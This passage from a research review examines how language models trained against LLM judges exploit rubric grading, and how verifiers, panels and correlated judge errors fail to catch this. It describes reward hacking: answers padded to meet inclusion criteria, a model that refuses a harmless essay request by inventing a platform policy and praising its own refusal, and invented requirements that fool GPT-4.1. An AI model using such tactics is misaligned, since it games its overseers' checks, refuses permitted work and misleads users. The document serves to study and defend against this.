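The weak judge also gave about seven times the number of incorrect credits that the strong one did, out of 53,447 across the four runs, while the exploitation rates differed by a factor of roughly two to four. The problem also occurred in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and climbed about 25 points.

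The level of the exploitation rate is hard to interpret because a judge with unstable verdicts may reject a criterion at one checkpoint and credit it at the next, which counts as new credit even if the model has learned nothing. The rate can also rise without any new exploits, because once the model stops meeting more criteria, the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the remaining new credit. Precision falls for the same reason when exploits are rare.

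The reward curves are better evidence. Random errors would not keep raising the training judge's total score, but under the weak judge it rose almost to the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed the panel's scores. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the figure in the paper's text is 25%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

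*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3 models. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-scored the answers. On medical questions, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. The two papers share an author and a company, Scale AI, so this is not a fully independent replication.

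### How the training judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each incorrect credit and sorted the explanations into three types. One of their criteria asks a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases).** The response compares plasma and red cells but leaves out the dilution.
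- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** A reader could work out the comparison from the response, which never makes it.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response says only that blood changes during pregnancy, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the claim.

The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges and both domains, so the strong judge made fewer errors but of similar kinds. However, the diagnoses came from GPT-5.4, itself a member of the panel, which was prompted to explain why the training judge "was fooled". It had no option to answer that the judge was right and the panel wrong.

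A verifier that sees the criterion is well suited to finding errors in how the training judge applied it. The panel reads the same prompt, response and rubric as the training judge, so a disagreement between them must come from how they applied the rubric and can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

### The same panel without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without the rubric.

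The same three models judged the same answers both times, so a weak judge can't explain this disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight rewards a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% rewards avoiding errors or other undesirable content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the inclusion criteria but contained more false claims.

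The 432 prompts on which neither version of the panel declared a tie break down as follows, by majority vote:

| | Without rubric: prefers untrained | Without rubric: prefers trained |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: prefers untrained | 51 | 8 |
| With rubric: prefers trained | 304 | 69 |

The rubric verdict barely predicts the blind verdict on any particular prompt. The blind panel preferred the untrained model on 82% of the prompts where the trained model won under the rubric, and on 86% of those where the untrained model won. If the blind panel is right about quality, these rubrics were nearly useless for choosing between the two models' answers.

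The other warning signs would not have revealed this. The strong-judge model's HealthBench score held up because HealthBench also uses rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues also used the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are when the rubric is removed. The gap closes as the model learns to write that way unprompted. It followed the panel's rubric score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it kept closing until the end of the strong-judge runs. But it measures progress towards the rubric, so it did not show that a blind panel would prefer the untrained model.

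### Was the blind panel reacting to quality or to length?

The judges without the rubric still had instructions about what to value. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then gave it an overall score. The ratings changed as follows between the untrained and trained models, on the original medical prompts and on HealthBench:

| Rating | Original prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
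| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Three of these dimensions penalise length. Conciseness does so explicitly, and the relevance scale includes padding in its description of a middling answer. Factual correctness depends on the number of errors, with 5 points for one or two incorrect claims and 3 points for three or four, so an answer three times as long with the same share of errors scores lower. The published correlations are consistent with a length penalty. When the model met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, it made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.008). More false claims may well be worse for a patient even if the error rate is constant, but they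 do not mean the model became less accurate.

The prompt ends with an instruction to the judges to count false claims and to score a response that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one. This fairly describes what the trained model was suspected of doing. So although the judges no longer saw the rubric, they were given a description of the likely exploit, which evaluators have reason to withhold. Because the experiment replaced one set of standards with another, it can't isolate the effect of removing the rubric.

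An ordinary preference for long answers would have favoured the trained model, so it can't explain the result. Judges also differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded answers that were more complete. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured very little length bias in any of 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though it warns against generalising beyond its single pairwise rubric. The blind panel's dislike of long answers therefore probably comes more from its instructions, or from actual padding in the answers, than from a built-in aversion to length.

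Mahmoud and colleagues did check for several other problems. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Each of the three judges favoured the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts. The blind preference for the untrained model also appeared in the other three runs. It was weakest in the science run with the strong judge, where the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

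On HealthBench, the rubric favoured the trained model while the blind panel favoured the untrained one on 33% of untied prompts, compared with 70% on the original prompts. This drop would be expected if the original rubrics caused the disagreement, because HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%). But the trained model's answers were also only 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts, so a panel that simply penalised length would have produced the same change.

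Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole curve by a constant, so it could not make that curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but a judge that consistently deducts a point per thousand characters would give steadily lower scores as the answers grew longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out errors that change with the model being trained, so they also examine which criteria the training judge overcredits and how the answers change.

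A length-matched comparison would be more informative. Researchers could cut the trained model's answers to the length of the untrained model's, or compare only pairs of similar length, and drop the instruction about long lists. Mahmoud and colleagues report no such test.

### What the human labels cover

Medical and science experts had labelled whether responses met individual criteria, producing about 3,200 labels across 100 prompts in each field. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of the panel and both training judges with these labels using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for passes and another for fails, then averages the two.

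| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' labels support treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker judge, but they don't show that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits, and some of those rejections may have been wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because a split panel never counts against the judge. But the rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous rejections are correct, and a macro-F1 of about 80 is low enough that many of them could be wrong.

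The labels also cover different rubrics, and the labelled responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against a judge. The blind comparison has no human labels, so the claim that the trained model's answers were worse overall depends entirely on three language models and the prompt they received. Each configuration was also trained only once, and Gupta and Joshi list this result among several central ones in the field that depend on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

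### How accurately models check a criterion they can see

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduces RuVerBench, a human-labelled benchmark for this narrower task. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one output with one criterion, and the model must say whether the output satisfies it. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and full records of coding agents' work in the other 843, averaging about 49,400 tokens. A hired team and an internal group labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.808). The researchers then settled the disagreements.

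The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on satisfied criteria and on unsatisfied ones. Guessing scores 50.

| | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models are about as accurate as the people. The human figures are somewhat too high, because any mistake that both groups made went into the answer key. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-120B by 2.5 points on research reports and 12.3 on coding, a much clearer lead than in the expert labels above. A strong panel may therefore help more when the evidence is scattered through a long record.

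For a single set of criteria, Youden's $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% on coding corresponds to $J \approx 0.79$, compared with 0.58 for Roy and colleagues' verifier. GPT-5.4 could still produce many false alarms because about 83% of the coding criteria were satisfied. If it erred equally often on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, only 64% of the violations it reported would be real.

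Some models wrongly accepted partial evidence, as Mahmoud and colleagues' training judges did, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. On coding, GPT-5.4 was too strict in this second way, while the Gemini and Claude models tended to overlook missing steps. Any two of these three made rather different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. That is still several times the overlap expected from independent errors at these accuracies (roughly 4% and 7%, if overlap means the share of the pair's errors that both made).

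Small changes in procedure could matter more than the choice of model. An instruction to be strict raised GPT-OSS-120B's coding score by 8.5 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Checking four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's coding score, often by more than 10 points, but had little consistent effect on scores for research reports. Mahmoud and colleagues had their graders check a whole rubric at once, about 26 criteria on average. The answers being graded were short, and grading each criterion separately changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

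These scores probably overstate how well judges would do in an adversarial evaluation. The outputs came from models doing ordinary tasks and were not optimised to mislead a judge. The researchers also removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several independent conditions, yet overlooking one part of a compound criterion was the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' finer breakdown, at 32.9%. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of harder, disputed criteria on which the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%.

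### When to withhold the criterion

Showing the verifier the criterion makes its task better defined, and some human evidence suggests that this helps. In *iRULER* (2026), two writing tutors agreed more closely with a language model that scored essays using a rubric than with one that had only the text (0.88 against 0.76 on a weighted agreement scale). But the tutors were experienced in rubric-based assessment and scored the essays by criterion, so the model with the rubric applied a standard much closer to theirs.

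A blind verifier can also miss exploits because it prefers responses that contain them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise and another without the bonus. The self-praising model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for the other. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares general answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that exploits like this happen to match the pairwise judge's preferences. This is only weak evidence, because the gap is small and the prompts differ.

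Some evidence also supports the concern that a verifier that sees the criterion may repeat the judge's misreading of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that all its LLM judges differed from human ratings in the same direction when a criterion relied on something unstated, such as the expectation that raters compare an essay with those of other language learners. Literal reading is one possible cause, but shared training or a reluctance to give top marks could also explain the result. Clearer wording may not solve the problem, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria, but they may not have agreed as closely with people.

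The better design depends on the suspected fault. If a judge may be giving credit for things that aren't in the response, the verifier needs to see the criterion. But if the criterion itself may reward bad responses, the verifier should see neither the criterion nor a description of the suspected exploit. Evaluators who suspect both faults can run both verifiers on the same responses and use their human labels on the disagreements. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, having doctors compare the two answers on 50 of the 304 disputed prompts would give an estimate of how often the blind panel was right, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

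## Errors that judge and verifier share

If humans label only the responses on which the judge and verifier disagree, they find only the mistakes that one of the two models caught. When both models pass a bad response, no human reviews it.

Suppose each of them misses 20% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Their errors are conditionally dependent if, among responses with the same true label, the verifier errs more often (or less often) where the judge erred. For miss rates $m_J$ and $m_V$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the share of bad responses that both miss is

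$$m_J m_V + \rho\sqrt{m_J(1-m_J)\,m_V(1-m_V)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 this is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$, three times as many. For 1,000 bad responses:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the judge, verifier catches them | 160 | 80 |
| Fool both | 40 | 120 |
| Fool only the verifier | 160 | 80 |
| Fool neither | 640 | 720 |

The verifier misses 200 bad responses in both columns, so a test on a random sample of bad responses would put its recall at 80% in each case. But an adversarial evaluation sends the verifier only the 200 bad responses that the judge missed. With correlated errors, the verifier misses 120 of those (60%), and the evaluation reports 80 exploits when there were 200.

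Correlated errors on genuine responses also lower the count. If the judge and verifier each wrongly reject 20% of genuine responses, again with a correlation of 0.5, the verifier wrongly flags only 10% of those the judge accepted. Among 1,000 high-scoring responses, of which 200 are exploits, the verifier then flags 80 exploits and 80 genuine responses, or 16% of the total. An evaluator who had measured the verifier's recall (80%) and false-positive rate (20%) on a general sample would apply the Rogan–Gladen correction and get $(0.16-0.20)/0.60$, an estimated exploit rate of minus 7%, when the true rate is 20%.

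Evaluators have to measure a verifier's recall on responses that fooled the judge, as Roy and colleagues did. Their verifier's 84% recall already reflects any errors it shares with their judge, but that figure would not carry over to the same verifier used with a different judge.

Improving the judge can lower the verifier's recall on the bad responses that the judge misses. Suppose the judge and verifier each miss 20% of bad responses, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The verifier then misses 52% of the bad responses that the judge misses. If the judge's miss rate falls to 5% and the correlation stays the same, that figure rises to 90%.

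### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Averaged over pairs of models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on HuggingFace, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would give 33%.

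Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on their errors by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 on HuggingFace. After allowing for shared developers, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors more often than two average models did, by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace.

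Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a generous baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved each model's tendency to choose particular wrong options. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. When two models shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample is too small to establish much, and one comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

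Kim and colleagues' measure also differs from the correlation in the worked example. It measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. It is still relevant when the judge and verifier both check facts from memory, because an attacker's false statement will pass both checks if both models have learned it as true.

Using the same data, Kim and colleagues treated one model as the judge and graded the other models against its answers instead of the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

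Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

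Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability, averaged over questions, that the two models choose the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracy as the real ones and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 80% accuracy and four options per question, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 0.65. If they agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means that the models agree no more than their accuracy explains.

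They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it (an average correlation of 0.84). Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since strong models resemble strong judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.65, all statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

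Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Kim and colleagues' simpler explanation, which requires no preference, is that a judge relying on its own knowledge will accept the mistakes it would make itself.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern, but the result is a correlation and the questions were all multiple choice. Both papers predate the current generation of models, so whether the trend has continued is unknown.

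### What a panel of judges is worth

A panel of judges is supposed to cancel out individual errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

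The judges erred on 32% of pairs on average, and the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For nine judges this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. (The formula describes how far averaging reduces noise, so "two votes" shouldn't be taken as a literal headcount.)

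The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72% of pairs, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The formula for correlated errors implies that when one typical panel member errs, another errs about 59% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro erred, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also erred about 72% of the time, compared with 32% overall.

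Several of Kohli's results suggest that the judges' shared errors are not just reasonable minority readings of sentences people disagree about. Shuffling each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty left a correlation of only 0.06, so difficulty accounts for little of the 0.39 correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the right choice is known, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

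*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling e-commerce data, found a similar level of dependence, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes. The two studies differ on the effect of a shared developer. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the correlations were about 0.44 and 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

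### Judging one's own output

When the attacker is also a language model, a verifier may be more lenient with responses that the verifier or a closely related model could have written.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for this leniency with 12 models that each served as both writer and judge. The judges marked individual criteria as met or unmet. On two benchmarks, a program could check whether each criterion was met. IFEval used instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench used software tests as criteria. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met. They divided the judge's rate on its own output by its average rate on unrelated models' output, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

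| Judge | IFEval (95% interval) | LiveCodeBench (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because GPT-5 hardly ever overrated other models' code, which makes the denominator very small. It was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench (97%). A strong programmer's failures may also be subtler than other models'. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest.

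That control covers outputs that are hard for judges in general, but not code that is hard for GPT-5 in particular. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it will write code that fits the misreading and may then approve the code for the same reason. The data do not separate this kind of error, shared by writer and judge, from favouritism. Either way, a model is a poor choice for checking attacks that it wrote.

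No program can check judgements on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the reference. Relative to that reference, and after accounting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama models showed no self-preference. The panel includes a model from every judge's family, so these figures are probably too low. The bias was stronger on criteria that penalise faults than on those that reward content, which is relevant to exploit verifiers because their task is to find faults.

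*ADVERSA* shows how easily a model can end up judging itself. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the models under attack and the three judges, so one judge in every conversation scored its own replies. The software marked each self-judged case, which lets others examine these cases separately. The paper concludes that its 15 conversations and about 336 judge calls are too few to measure the size or even the direction of any bias. The bias could go either way, because a safety-trained model might excuse its own harmful replies or might be unusually strict about them.

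The voting rule gave some protection, because an attack counted as successful only if at least two of the three judges scored the reply 4 or 5 out of 5. All three judges agreed on each of the four successes, so removing the self-judge would not have changed any of them. Removing it could have changed the outcome of other conversations only where the remaining two judges disagreed about whether a reply reached 4.

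### A judge's exploits that also fool the standard

The most worrying evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold standard", had it score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some judges learned to output a score directly, while others also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the reward for training another model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-OSS-120B, the verifier in this report's terms, then scored that model's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

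With judges that scored directly, the verifier worked as intended. Its scores eventually fell while the judge's climbed to nearly 9. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this divergence.

Both scores rose when the judges had learned from the verifier's reasoning. The verifier's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues found an exploit when they read the trained Llama model's answers, though the score curves alone would have suggested success. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a marker announcing the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. They inspected more than 100 examples, and all of them used this strategy.

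GPT-OSS-120B's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because they had appeared in earlier trials. Liu and colleagues added rules specifically for this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it. Telling a verifier what to look for may not help if it can't distinguish the response from its own instructions.

The exploit also worked on a judge that had not been used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% there, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3, but it scored 39.1% on harder general prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. This second model invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended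 to treat them as the user's.

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the verifier's written reasoning. Models trained with these judges fooled the judges but not the verifier, which suggests that the shared weakness came from training judges on that reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with the verifier | Did the exploits fool the verifier too? |
|---|---|---|
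| Qwen3-4B, trained on the verifier's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the verifier's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, direct scores with the verifier's rubrics | 89.7 | No |

Agreement on ordinary responses (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100) barely predicts the outcomes in the last column. The two 4B judges' scores differ by less than a point, but their outcomes were opposite, and the judge that agreed most closely with the verifier did not pass on the weakness. The agreement score between a judge and a verifier is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they share exploits.

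This result supports only limited conclusions. The Llama model did this well on Arena-Hard, but the two Qwen models trained in the same way did not. The judge had also learned directly from its verifier, so the two were more closely related than most pairs, although developers do train models on each other's outputs. Both of the fooled judges, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI, so the experiment does not show whether another developer's model would have detected the trick, which a person notices at once.

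### Choosing a verifier with different errors

Using another developer's model as the verifier is the easiest remedy, but the gain seems modest. The verifier in the worked example misses 20% of bad responses overall. If the judge has the same miss rate, *SynthAVE*'s correlations imply that the verifier would miss 62% of the bad responses that a judge from its own family misses, and 47% of those that an unrelated judge misses. With Kohli's correlations, the figures are 55% and 51%. These correlations come from ordinary labelling tasks and cover errors of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to adversarial evaluation. But all four figures are well above the 20% that independence would give.

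A less accurate verifier can be the better choice if its errors correlate less with the judge's. One that misses 30% of bad responses, with a correlation of 0.2, misses about 48% of those that fool the judge, while the original verifier, with a correlation of 0.5, misses 60%. Evaluators who pick the top model on a leaderboard will tend to get a verifier whose errors correlate more with the judge's, because the most accurate models share the most errors. The verifier should also be unrelated to the attacker, given the evidence on self-preference.

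Results conflict on whether a panel is more accurate than its best member. In Kohli's experiments, the best single judge equalled or beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one dataset, because weaker members outvoted it. But identifying the best judge requires true labels, so an evaluator without them might still prefer a panel. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed all its members. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families lowered self-preference ratios without eliminating the bias, and was at least as accurate as its members. A panel helps most when few of its members make the same mistake.

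Disagreement within a panel may be more useful than its average verdict. A second paper called *Judging the Judges*, subtitled *Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model with two judges and tested it on HealthBench. The model scored 0.307 when trained on the judges' average, worse than with the better judge alone (0.338). Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. An evaluator could have people review such responses instead of ignoring them. In Kohli's data, however, the nine judges split on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, so people would have had to read two-thirds of the set and would still have missed the 29 unanimous errors. Mahmoud and colleagues' rule of counting only unanimous rejections also fails to catch errors that every judge makes.

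Using a program as the verifier is a more definite change, because programs tend to err by rejecting correct answers rather than by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A program that accepted no wrong answers would catch every exploit that consists of a wrong final answer, whatever had caused the judge to accept it, and its false alarms would be easy to review. It is also immune to the short strings that cause many LLM judges to approve an empty answer.

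A program checks only what someone wrote it to check. Gupta and Joshi report that the rate at which models exploited script-based graders of tool use ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, once someone had read a few examples, a search for the end-of-response marker would have caught the exploit, but further training against that search would probably have removed the marker. When responses are open-ended, programs are best used to check the parts with a definite answer, such as whether a quoted policy exists.

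### Estimating error rates without true labels

If judge and verifier both label every response, the pattern of their agreement contains some information about their accuracy. Latent-class methods use this pattern to estimate error rates when nobody knows the true labels. ("Latent" refers to the hidden true class, here exploit or genuine.)

Hui and Walter published the standard version for medical tests in 1980. Two tests on one group of patients produce four counts (both positive, both negative and two kinds of disagreement), three of which are independent once the group's size is fixed. The five unknowns are each test's recall and false-positive rate, and the prevalence. A second group with a different prevalence adds three independent counts and one unknown, which makes six equations in six unknowns.

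The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the two tests' errors are independent given the true class. A verifier is likely to miss deliberate exploits more often than ordinary mistakes, so using ordinary responses as one group and attacks as the other would probably violate the first assumption. The method also needs verifier labels for low-scoring responses, which a Verified Fool Rate evaluation never collects.

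Dependence between the judge's and the verifier's errors is the most damaging problem. Allowing for one correlation on exploits and another on genuine responses adds two unknowns and no equations. An evaluator who assumes independence anyway will attribute all agreement between the models to accuracy, even when it comes from shared errors.

In the worked example, the judge and verifier each catch 800 of the 1,000 bad responses, and with a correlation of 0.5 they catch 720 of the same ones. This calculation assumes that the bad responses are divided between two groups with different exploit rates and that neither model ever flags a genuine response. Hui and Walter's method assumes independence, under which the share of the judge's catches that the verifier also makes equals the verifier's recall. It therefore estimates recall at $720/800$, or 90%, when the true figure is 80%. It estimates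 the number of bad responses at $800/0.9$, or 889, when there are 1,000.

| | Truth | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each model | 80% | 90% |
| Bad responses | 1,000 | 889 |
| Bad responses that both miss | 120 | 9 |

The estimate reproduces every observed count exactly, so checking the model's fit would reveal no problem. Larger samples would reduce the estimate's variance but not its bias.

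With three or more judges, a single group is enough, and Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each judge's error rates and the true labels together. When Kohli tried it on the nine-judge panel, it labelled 70.7% of the sentence pairs correctly, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%. When most judges share a mistake, the method treats the mistake as the true label and assigns higher error rates to the judges that avoided it. Some newer methods model the correlations between judges, and Kohli cites one that reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. They still need an assumption about which agreements come from shared error and which from shared accuracy.

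True labels for a sample of the responses that both models passed would make it possible to estimate how many of those responses are bad. If the 1,000 bad responses came with 1,000 genuine ones, judge and verifier would both pass 1,120, of which 120 were bad. People could label a random 200 of the 1,120 and estimate the number of bad responses to within about 48 either way, which is rough but enough to rule out 9.

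## Audits against human labels

To audit an automated grader, researchers take responses it has labelled, have people relabel them, and recompute the reported result from the human labels. Most such audits concern jailbreaks, attacks meant to make a model give harmful help it would normally refuse. In these, the reported result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the grader counts as successful. The grader is the judge and the people are the verifier. A harmless response that the grader counts as a success is an exploit, even if nobody meant to fool the grader.

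### One set of responses, four success rates

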